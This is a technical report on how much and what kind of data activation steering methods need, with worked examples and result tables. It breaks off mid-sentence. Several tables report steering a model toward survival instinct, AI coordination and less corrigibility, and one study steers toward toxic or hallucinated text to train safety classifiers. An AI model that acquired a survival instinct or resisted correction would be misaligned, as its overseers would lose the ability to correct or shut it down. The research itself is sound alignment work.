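# Data requirements of activation steering methods for language models

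## Activation steering and the data it uses

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. The prompt and the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same. Usually, an engineer adds one fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations at a chosen point in the model. This shifts the output towards more or less of some behaviour, such as flattery or refusal.

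Two older techniques can also change a model's behaviour: prompting, which asks for the behaviour in words, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on examples. Steering does not clearly beat them. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. No steering method produced more of the target behaviour than a good prompt without also doing more damage to qualities such as fluency, knowledge and safety. Steering's advantage is that users can strengthen, weaken or reverse the vector without retraining the model.

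Finding a steering vector requires data. The standard method starts from two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Other methods need only examples of one kind, a single text, or, after a lot of preparatory work, a one-sentence description. So the data a person has largely determines which methods they can use.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an ID number. A lookup table turns each ID into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens and outputs a vector of the same length. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector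 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to generate the next.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so each token has, in effect, a single running vector that passes through all the layers. Researchers call this the residual stream, and most steering acts on it. Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model used in much of the early steering work, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, and a steering method has to specify which of them to read and which to change.

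The rationale for activation steering is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode many human-recognisable features, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in activation space. If a feature is encoded this way, moving an activation along its direction strengthens the feature. Braun considers the strong form of the hypothesis, that nearly all features are encoded this way, almost certainly false for current language models. There is much better evidence for the weak form, that some features are approximately encoded this way. The lack of such a direction for some features probably helps explain why some behaviours are hard to steer however good the examples are.

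### The steering equation

The basic intervention is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation of one token at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h, and α is the steering strength, a single number. The result h' goes to the next layer in place of h. A positive α pushes the activation towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. Suppose activations had only three entries, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0.1, 0.4, 0) and α = 2. Then h' = h + αv = (0.4, −0.2, 0.5).

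*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) adds it at every token of the prompt as well. Ong and colleagues also scale v to length 1 and multiply it by a further factor that evens out the difference in size between layers.

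Without such a correction, a steering strength means little outside the paper that reports it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried values of α up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layer in question. In other papers, a typical value is 1 or 2. The trade-off does carry over between papers, since steering has no effect if α is too small and ruins the text if α is too large.

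### One contrastive pair

The vector v has to come from somewhere, and most often it comes from contrastive pairs, two examples that share a prompt and differ in whether the behaviour is present. A much-used source is the model-written evaluations, a collection of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants that Ethan Perez and colleagues released in 2022. (The release also has a part written by people, and Panickssery and colleagues drew mainly on that.) One of its behaviours is "myopic reward", choosing a small reward now over a larger one later. Braun builds a pair from one of its questions like this:

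| Part of the text | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after one week of waiting: which would you prefer? | The same |
| Choice (A) | 100 dollars after a week | The same |
| Choice (B) | 10 dollars right now | The same |
| Ending | Answer: (B | Answer: (A |

The model processes the two finished texts in separate runs, without generating anything. Braun records the output of layer 13 at the position of the answer letter, which is B in one text and A in the other. Earlier positions would show no difference, because the model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, and the two texts are identical up to the letter. Subtracting the activation for A from the activation for B gives a list of 4,096 differences.

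A single list of this kind is a poor steering vector because it also contains whatever distinguishes the letter B from the letter A. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations on such questions always separate by letter, whether or not they separate by behaviour. Averaging over many questions, with the myopic answer sometimes under A and sometimes under B, cancels out the difference between the letters. Braun averages over 250 pairs for each vector, then tests the vector by giving the steered model different questions that stop at the open bracket and letting it choose the letter.

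### Extraction, tuning and evaluation

This process uses data at three points. Extraction data are the examples used to compute v. Tuning data are further examples used to choose the layer and the steering strength. Evaluation data are examples not used for either choice, held out to measure how well the steered model performs.

Researchers tend to highlight the number of examples used to extract a steering vector, which can be well below the total used. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) report their data use unusually fully in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered models towards toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful text to produce training material for safety classifiers. For each behaviour, they computed the vector from 128 pairs (256 examples) and held back another 100 positive and 100 negative examples for tuning. Tuning therefore used 44%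 of the 456 labelled examples. The test data was additional and came from the official test splits of the source datasets.

How much tuning data people use varies enormously:

- Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use 300 multiple-choice examples for extraction, 50 for tuning and 50 for testing. For free-text answers they use 128, 32 and 32 pairs.
- *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tunes on 30 synthetic examples, separate from both of its test benchmarks.
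- *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) begins with two layers and five strengths, and compares the ten combinations on five questions sampled from the set that had already served for generating the pairs.

Five questions cost next to nothing, but with so few, the winning combination may owe a good deal to luck.

Tuning examples can also be easier to produce. When the model answers in free text, tuning requires only prompts, not a good and a bad answer to each, since a judge model (another language model that scores the outputs) can rate each answer for the behaviour and for fluency. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, provides 144 labelled examples per concept for extraction. It uses only ten instructions per concept for the strength, which is chosen on half of them and scored on the other half.

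The effort then shifts from labelling to computing. Hundia and colleagues run a full search over 22 layers and five strengths, which takes 110 steered runs for every behaviour. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this search is the main obstacle in practice, because a useful vector often exists but the layer and strength at which it works are hard to find.

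Extraction data can help choose the layer, which reduces the amount of tuning needed. Hundia and colleagues rank layers by how cleanly the positive and negative extraction examples separate along the steering vector, which takes no further runs of the model. Testing only the top three layers took 15 runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97% of the best achievable improvement on multiple-choice questions. Robertson and colleagues rank layers by how well the individual differences agree in direction, and needed about 40% fewer trials to come within 5% of the best result they found. Both methods still need tuning data to choose the steering strength.

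Steering vectors also need to be tested because extraction always returns a vector, whether or not it has any effect. Ong and colleagues computed vectors for 67 behaviours in three models, then checked whether each one reliably shifted its target behaviour in the intended direction. Between 47 and 52 passed, depending on the model. The 15 to 20 that failed looked no different from the others before testing.

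Evaluation data must be kept separate from all of these steps. *Playing Devil's Advocate* notes that choosing the strength on the test questions inflates the result, so the study splits its questions in half. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer by testing every layer on the same 50 held-out questions they used for their multiple-choice results. Choosing the best of 32 layers this way inflates their figures, though probably only slightly, because the effect peaked at or near layer 13 for every behaviour they tried. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of strengths introduces a similar bias.

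### Two meanings of "single direction"

The term "steering vector" causes some confusion because it is used in two senses. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) gives the original, much stricter definition, in which a vector is a steering vector for a particular text only if adding it makes the model reproduce that text exactly. The data needed is then the text itself. The term now covers any vector added to make a behaviour more or less likely.

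"Mean difference" and "single direction" sound like names for competing methods. They are answers to different questions. "Mean difference" (also "difference-in-means" or "DiffMean") refers to how someone estimated the vector: average the positive activations, average the negative ones, subtract. "Single direction" refers to how many dimensions the intervention changes. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) writes down the general case, in which one adds k directions at once, each with its own strength:

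h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

The ordinary steering equation is the case k = 1. A mean-difference vector is also a single direction. Robertson and colleagues use "rank-1 steering" to mean adding one vector at one layer, and they compute that vector as a mean difference. Wu and colleagues include the mean difference, principal components and linear probes among the methods that learn a "rank-1" subspace.

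From here on, this report uses "single-direction method" only for methods that take one direction from something other than two class means, since that distinction is useful for discussing data. The direction may be a principal component (the direction along which a set of activations varies most), the weights of a trained classifier, a vector optimised to produce certain outputs, or an entry in a learned dictionary of directions.

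### What each family needs

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) states that almost all steering methods require contrastive samples. Yang and colleagues' catalogue broadly supports this, since 26 of its 33 entries use positive and negative examples of the target concept.

The seven exceptions need more data than they appear to. Three are generators, networks that produce an intervention from a description in words, and these need a lot of data in advance. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains its generator on thousands of steering prompts. *UniSteer* (2026) trains on activations, each paired with a written condition derived from a label or other annotation of the text. Another exception takes its direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. In the table, "once" marks data that someone has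 to supply only once per model and can then use for many behaviours.

| Method family | Positive examples | Negative examples | Pairing | Target text | Unlabelled corpus | Description in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Yes | Yes | Usual, not essential | No | No | No |
| Principal component of the positive set | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Principal component of activation differences | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes at random | No | No | No |
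| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Vector optimised on outputs that show the behaviour | Yes | No | No | Yes, the positive examples | No | No |
| Vector optimised on preferences between outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, both outputs | No | No |
| Vector optimised to reproduce one text | No | No | No | Yes, one | No | No |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | No | No | No | No | Once | Yes |
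| Dictionary feature chosen by its score on examples | Yes | Yes | No | No | Once | No |
| Trained generator | Once, for many other behaviours | No | No | Once, for some generators | No | Yes |

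## Mean-difference methods and their two labelled sets

Mean-difference methods usually start from contrastive pairs, but the calculation ignores the pairing and needs only two labelled sets. Collecting the data in pairs still strongly affects what goes into those sets, and therefore what the vector contains.

### The formula

Suppose the positive set gives n activations p₁, …, pₙ and the negative set gives m activations q₁, …, qₘ, all from the same layer. The mean-difference vector is

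v = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n − (q₁ + … + qₘ)/m

The sets can have different sizes. Panickssery and colleagues use a paired version, which needs equal numbers. They subtract within each pair and then average the differences:

v = [(p₁ − q₁) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)]/n

When n = m, the two formulas give the same vector, because grouping the p terms and the q terms in the second formula turns it into the first. Pairing the examples differently only reorders the q terms, which doesn't change their sum, so the vector does not depend on which positive example is paired with which negative one.

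Take two positive activations, (3,1) and (5,3), and two negative ones, (1,1) and (1,3). There are two ways to pair them:

| Pairing | First difference | Second difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) with (1,1); (5,3) with (1,3) | (2,0) | (4,0) | (3,0) |
| (3,1) with (1,3); (5,3) with (1,1) | (2,−2) | (4,2) | (3,0) |

Subtracting the means directly gives the same answer: (4,2) − (1,2) = (3,0).

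The individual differences do depend on the pairing. In the first row, both point the same way as the average, while in the second they point 45 and 27 degrees away from it. This matters for any procedure that uses the differences individually. Braun, for example, uses their agreement in direction to predict how reliably a vector will steer. The first row would score higher on this test, although both rows produce the same vector. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that accept a plain list of labelled prompts from methods that require pairs, and the mean difference is of the first kind.

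### Why matched prompts help

Collecting pairs is still worthwhile because it controls what goes into the two sets. An activation reflects the behaviour in a text, but also the text's topic, length, style and wording. As a rough approximation, treat these as parts that add up. Then

v = difference in behaviour + difference in everything else

where each difference is the average over the positive set minus the average over the negative set. If every prompt appears once in each set, the prompts contribute equally to both means and cancel. This is why Panickssery and colleagues keep the question fixed and change only the answer. The cancellation is not perfect, because a model computes each activation from the whole text so far, and the same behaviour may look different in different contexts.

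In the example above, suppose the second number records the topic, with 1 for cookery and 3 for law. Each set has one example on each topic, so the topic cancels out and the vector is (3,0). If a second cookery example, (1,1), replaces the negative example about law, (1,3), the negative mean becomes (1,1) and the vector becomes (3,1). Adding this vector pushes the model towards both the behaviour and law. Collecting a thousand more examples with the same imbalance would not help, because the two means would still differ in topic.

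Chance imbalances are less serious. If someone draws unmatched prompts at random from one source, the topics in the two sets will differ a little, but the difference roughly halves each time the sets quadruple in size. In this case, matching mostly reduces the number of examples needed.

It is unclear how much pairing reduces the number of examples needed. Under a 2023 blog post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, one commenter first credited the method's efficiency to its pairs. The commenter changed their mind after seeing an experiment by Sheng Liu and colleagues in which independently drawn positive and negative examples also worked well. Both samples still came from a collection of pairs, so their topics and styles were balanced on average, which makes the result less surprising.

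Matching cannot remove a difference that occurs within every pair, such as the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) balanced the letters across 40 datasets, as well as "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. The vectors still tended to work better when the desired answer was in one position than in the other, and the favoured position varied between datasets. Balancing therefore keeps the average letter difference out of the vector, but the model may still respond to the vector more under one letter than the other.

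Other differences between the sets come with the behaviour itself and are harder to balance. The sycophancy post computed a vector from texts that flatter the user and texts that do not, then subtracted it to make Llama 2 7B Chat more honest. This occasionally introduced factual errors, which the post attributes to the model also becoming more disagreeable. Text that does not flatter someone often disagrees with them, so the two sets differed in agreement as well as flattery, and the vector contained both differences. Fixing this would require examples of polite, agreeable honesty in the non-flattering set.

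### From one pair to hundreds

The smallest possible version, activation addition, uses one example of each kind. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They take a short positive prompt, such as "Love", and a short negative one, such as "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens. They then run the model on both, subtract the negative prompt's activations from the positive prompt's at one layer, multiply the difference by a steering strength, and add the result to the activations for the user's prompt. One steered model completed "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

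The negative prompt can be the opposite of the positive prompt, a denial of it, or almost empty. Turner and colleagues made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the word "weddings". In GPT-2-XL, this vector raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. Single-word vectors for other topics had much smaller effects, making the model mention their topic 5 to 20% more often, except for "art", where the gain was smaller still.

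In a toxicity test on random samples of 1,000 prompts, steering cut the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, an older Meta model, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3. It also made OPT's text noticeably less fluent. These improvements are modest, but extracting the steering vectors took little data.

A steering vector computed from a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", captures every difference between the two words, including their spelling and the phrases in which each usually appears. Panickssery and colleagues reported that this single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the choice of prompts. Their own method, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from incidental differences.

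"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition", published in December 2023, used between 290 and 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each of seven behaviours. The table gives the size of each extraction set and the effect of steering on Llama 2 13B Chat. Each score is the average probability, over 50 test questions, that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. "Corrigibility" means willingness to let people correct or change the model, and "AI coordination" means siding with other AI systems.

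| Behaviour | Pairs for extraction | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

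Panickssery and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they describe the effect as consistent across all seven behaviours. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy here, even though the vector was built from 1,000 pairs. Corrigibility had the fewest pairs and changed the most, so the behaviour evidently matters more than the number of pairs, at least in this range.

Some of the vectors also changed free-text answers, which matter more in practice because few users ask multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 scored the 7B model's answers from 0 to 10 for each behaviour. Adding the vector raised the score for myopic reward from 1.65 to 4.38 and for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70. The refusal score stayed at 4.62, although the same vector had raised the probability of refusing in multiple-choice questions from 0.74 to 0.89. A mean difference computed from answer letters therefore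 does not always change free-text answers.

### Labelled answers and attention heads

Researchers can match the two sets with pairs, or by collecting several positive and several negative answers to each question. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used the second approach to make models more truthful. Its data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. Each question has an average of 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, which gave 5,918 question-and-answer texts labelled true or false.

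The true and false answers are to the same questions, so subtracting the means removes most of the topic, even though the answers are not paired one to one. Some of the topic can remain if, for example, a question has two true answers and six false ones, because it would count for more in the negative mean than in the positive mean.

Li and colleagues do not steer the residual stream directly. They change the outputs of some attention heads, the components within each layer that bring in information from other tokens. The labels serve two purposes:

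1. For every head, they record its output at the last token of each text and train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then rank the heads by how accurately their probes classify answers held back from training. The best head reached 83.3%, while many were no better than chance.
2. For each of the top 48 heads, they compute the mean output on true answers minus the mean output on false answers. While the model generates an answer, they shift the head's output in that direction, by a multiple of how much its outputs normally vary along it.

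The method uses the probes to choose where to steer and the mean difference to set the direction. Li and colleagues used 81 of the benchmark's questions to choose 48 heads and a steering strength of 15. For the main results, they split the benchmark in half, computed the directions on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves.

The main measure combines truthfulness with informativeness, so a model cannot score highly by answering "I have no comment" to everything. On Alpaca, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions also improved results on other question sets without further tuning, but by much less. For example, LLaMA 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, rose from 46.6% to 51.3%.

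### When the examples have no partners

Many behaviours do not come in natural pairs. For example, a request to build a bomb has no obvious harmless counterpart, nor does a fantasy story have an obvious opposite. Subtracting the mean activation of one set from that of the other still works, because it does not require matched examples. Andy Arditi and colleagues made this unpaired form well known in 2024 with their work on refusal, which compares activations on harmful and harmless requests.

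Unpaired pools may differ in more than the behaviour. Harmful requests tend to be about weapons, drugs and hacking, while a pool of harmless requests might be mostly about recipes and homework. Without pairs to control for topic, length and format, researchers have to check these across the whole pools.

It might seem simpler to leave out the negative set and steer with the mean of the positive examples. In the four-point example this would mean adding (4,2) instead of (3,0), which pushes the second number up by 2 although that number has nothing to do with the behaviour. In real models the problem is worse. Activations do not scatter evenly around zero, and in many models most of them share a large offset in one direction whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write the activation for example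 i as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + noiseᵢ

where f is the direction of the behaviour, αᵢ is how strongly the example shows it, and b is the offset that all texts share. Averaging over many positive examples removes most of the noise and leaves αf + b, with α the average of the αᵢ. The offset b is large and carries no information about the behaviour, so it has to go. In a mean difference with a proper negative set, b appears in both means and cancels automatically.

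Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to steer towards behaviours with no clear opposite. Their method, mean-centring, subtracts the mean activation over general text from the mean activation over the positive set, so general text serves as the negative set. They used 200 general texts from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. For the positive sets, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres (fantasy, science fiction and sports) and 500 short passages of loving text.

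Jorgensen and colleagues showed the effect of the subtraction in GPT-2-XL by looking up which words each vector most resembles. Without the subtraction, the vectors for all three genres had the same top five words ("unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful"), in the same or nearly the same order. With it, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

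They also tested whether subtracting the general mean helped on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word from English into French. For each task, they averaged the activations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, over prompts containing worked examples, then added this average to the model's activations on prompts without examples. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% after subtracting the general mean. Most of the improvement came from the capital and French tasks, and at some layers the subtraction did not help.

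General text is easy to obtain as a negative set, but it matches most positive sets poorly. A short story by GPT-3.5 differs from a typical web page in length, style and authorship as well as genre, and the vector reflects all of these differences. Subtracting the mean activation of the science fiction and sports stories would probably isolate fantasy better.

The choice of positive set also affects what steering changes. When Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small away from toxic comments, using loving passages as the positive set made its text less toxic but also much more positive in tone. Using ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity and changed the tone less.

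### Using the whole dataset as the negative set

Another option is to subtract the mean of all examples, including the positive ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) recommends this when no matched negatives are available. The behaviour is then present on both sides of the subtraction, which shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction.

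Suppose a fraction r of the examples is positive. Write P for the mean of the positive examples and Q for the mean of the rest. The mean of the whole dataset is rP + (1 − r)Q, so

P − [rP + (1 − r)Q] = (1 − r)(P − Q)

This is the ordinary mean difference multiplied by 1 − r. In the four-point example, r is one half and the overall mean is (2.5,2). Subtracting it from (4,2) gives (1.5,0), which is half of (3,0) and points in the same direction. Since users choose the steering strength separately, the shorter length matters only when nearly every example is positive. When r is 0.95, for instance, the vector keeps a twentieth of its length, and small errors in the means can be large relative to it.

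Venhoff and colleagues used the rule on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They generated 500 reasoning tasks, ran small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on them, and used GPT-4o to label passages showing behaviours such as backtracking (abandoning one approach for another) or expressing uncertainty. For each behaviour, the positive mean covers the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, and the negative mean covers the full dataset. The identity above is only approximate here because the two means average over tokens slightly differently. Venhoff and colleagues then rescaled every vector to a standard length, which removes the effect of the factor 1 − r.

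In tests on 50 new tasks, adding one of the vectors made the model backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

The full dataset is a much closer match to the positive passages than general text is. The positive and negative activations come from the same model working on the same collection of tasks, so most differences in style and subject cancel. Nobody has to write or select negative examples, but a person or GPT-4o has to find the positive passages.

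### Why take the difference of the means?

Another way to use two labelled sets is to train a classifier to separate them and steer along its weights. Nora Belrose gave a theoretical reason to prefer the mean difference in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. The argument is about cases where the labels do not quite capture the concept the model uses. For example, a person might label statements as true or false while the model tracks something closer to what most people believe.

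Assume the model computes its own version of the concept from an activation h as a linear score, s(h) = β·h + c, where β is an unknown vector and c is a constant. The only other assumption is that the score predicts the person's labels with a lower average loss than giving the same guess for every example. The loss can be any function that is convex and never increases as the score moves towards the correct label, which includes the usual losses for training classifiers.

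Let δ be the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. Then β·δ is the average score of the positive examples minus the average score of the negative examples. Suppose β·δ ≤ 0. Because the penalty is convex, replacing each example's score with the average for its class cannot increase the expected penalty. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, since this doesn't lower the positive scores or raise the negative ones. Every example now has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption that no constant does. Hence β·δ > 0.

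Adding a vector u to an activation changes the model's score by β·u. By the result just given, adding δ raises the score for every β that fits the assumption. If u points in any other direction, even one close to δ, adding u lowers the score for some such β.

The four-point example, where δ is (3,0), shows how this can happen. Suppose someone steers along (0.8,0.6) instead, and the model's β is (1,−2). With c = 0, the positive examples score 1 and −1 and the negative ones score −1 and −5, so the positives score higher on average and β·δ is 3. (Rescaling β and choosing c suitably makes the score beat a constant guess.) Adding (0.8,0.6) lowers the score, changing it by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, while adding (1,0), the direction of δ, raises it by 1.

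*Ever wanted to mindwipe an LLM?* explains a related result about deleting a concept from activations. Making the two class means equal is necessary and sufficient to stop every linear classifier from beating a constant guess. A follow-up post by EleutherAI extends the worst-case argument from adding a concept to deleting it.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect on the model's score, and the effect can be tiny. It also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly and that δ is the true difference in means, which a small sample can only estimate. It doesn't rule out side effects from a vector that also contains topic or disagreeableness. Steering along β would be better if β were known, but the argument supports the mean difference as a safe choice when β is unknown, as it usually is.

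Li and colleagues found some support for the mean difference when they compared several directions on LLaMA 7B, tuning the strength separately for each. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. But at those strengths, the mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe weights did, so part of its advantage may come from tolerating stronger steering. The experiment covered one concept in one model. AxBench, covered in the next section, tests the same choice on many more concepts.

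## Directions from principal components and trained classifiers

The theoretical argument for the mean difference concerns the worst case, so other directions could still do better in practice. Most alternatives, including principal components and linear probes, use the same labelled examples.

### The first principal component of the differences

Andy Zou and colleagues popularised the principal-component approach in 2023 under the name "representation engineering". It has five steps:

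1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour. For honesty, one prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other asks it to pretend to be a dishonest one, and both continue with the same statement.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record one activation from each, at the same layer and position.
3. Subtract one activation from the other within each pair, then reverse the sign of about half the differences at random.
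4. Compute the first principal component of the resulting vectors.
5. Use a few labelled examples to decide which way the component should point.

Step 3 discards the information about which prompt in each pair is the honest one because of how principal components are calculated. The standard calculation first subtracts the mean d̄ from every difference dᵢ, then finds the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of the squares of u·(dᵢ − d̄). If every difference runs from the negative example to the positive one, d̄ is the mean-difference vector. Subtracting it removes the shift that the method is supposed to find and leaves only the variation between pairs.

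The four-point example from the previous section shows the problem. Without any sign changes, the two ways of pairing the points give:

| Differences | Mean difference | After subtracting the mean | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) and (4,0) | (3,0) | (−1,0) and (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (2,−2) and (4,2) | (3,0) | (−1,−2) and (1,2) | (1,2)/√5 |

Re-pairing the points does not change the mean difference, but it rotates the principal component by 63 degrees. If the second coordinate represents the topic, steering along (1,2)/√5 changes the topic twice as much as the behaviour. The first row gives the right direction only because its two pairs happen to differ in nothing but the size of the shift.

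Reversing half the signs mostly fixes this. The average of the differences is now close to zero, so subtracting it removes very little, and the shift δ appears as variation between +δ and −δ. Write each original difference as δ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that pair's departure from the mean. After the reversals, the variance along u is approximately

(u·δ)² + average of (u·eᵢ)²

The first principal component is therefore close to δ when the shift is large compared with the disagreement between pairs. If each difference in the second row occurs many times, with half of the copies reversed, the component is 17 degrees from (1,0) instead of 63, so pairing still matters, but much less.

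A principal component has no preferred sign, because the variance is the same along u and −u. Step 5 therefore needs labels. One computes u·h for a few labelled examples and reverses u if the positive examples score lower on average. Since the labels only determine the sign, a handful is enough if the positive and negative examples separate clearly along u.

Zou and colleagues also apply the method to texts with no natural partners, by pairing them at random. The difference between two independently drawn activations has twice the covariance of a single activation, so the first principal component of many such differences is approximately that of the activations. Random pairing therefore finds a direction for the behaviour only if the behaviour is the largest source of variation in the texts. It needs no labels, but it requires stricter control of topic, length and style.

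### When the largest variation is something else

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that principal components can miss a shift that the mean difference recovers exactly. They start from an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*:

h⁺ = h⁻ + v\*

If the differences between paired activations are all identical, their mean is v\*, but they have no variance and therefore no first principal component. The activations themselves have a first principal component, but it follows whatever varies most between the examples, which could be the topic, and may be perpendicular to v\*.

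They also prove that, for any set of pairs, the mean difference δ is the vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. With d = h⁺ − h⁻, this follows from

average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − δ‖² + ‖δ − v‖²

because only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = δ.

This is a standard property of averages, and it is weaker evidence about steering than it might seem, because a vector can bring activations closer together on average without much effect on the model's answers. The ideal case is also a little unfair to representation engineering, because Im and Li's formula omits the sign reversals. If it included them, the differences would be a mixture of v\* and −v\*, and the first principal component would recover the direction perfectly.

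Im and Li tested the methods more directly by steering Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 towards seven behaviours. The multiple-choice columns below give the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour. The free-text columns give GPT-4's rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, with the vector added, minus its rating with the vector subtracted. "PC" is the principal component of the differences. "One-boxing" means favouring one of the two standard answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

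| Behaviour | Choice: mean difference | Choice: PC | Choice: probe | Free text: mean difference | Free text: PC | Free text: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 69 | 47 | 42 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 86 | 64 | 79 | 2.28 | −0.16 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 65 | 51 | 54 | 2.66 | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 88 | 64 | 79 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 65 | 36 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
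| Survival instinct | 62 | 55 | 43 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 64 | 54 | 56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.52 |

The mean difference performed best on all seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test. In free text, the probe did better than the mean difference on three of the seven, and its average effect was larger (1.65 against 1.09), mostly because of its result on corrigibility. The principal component had almost no effect in free text.

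Differences in vector length probably explain part of these gaps. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length 1 and the probe's weight vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it, but left the mean difference unscaled. For the multiple-choice test, they tried the same six strengths, from 0.5 to 3, on every vector. They note that the probe's vector for corrigibility was similar in direction to the mean difference but much shorter. A wider range of strengths might have closed some of the gap.

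On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the answer showing the behaviour, adding the longer mean-difference vector lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while adding the probe vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. The mean difference is long enough to move a typical negative activation into the positive set, so it may push an activation that is already there too far.

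### Steering along a probe's weights

A linear probe estimates the probability that an activation h comes from the positive set:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. The weights have one entry for each entry of h, so w can serve as a steering vector.

If a probe's weights w and bias b start at zero and the two sets are of equal size, the first step of gradient descent moves w along the mean difference, so a probe stopped after one step is a mean-difference vector. Im and Li trained theirs for 1,000 steps, and each later step moves the weights towards a direction that separates the two sets better.

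What separates the sets best may not be what steers best. A simple classifier called the linear discriminant makes this easy to see. It picks the direction with the largest squared gap between the two class averages relative to the spread within the classes. For the four points, this direction is (2,−1):

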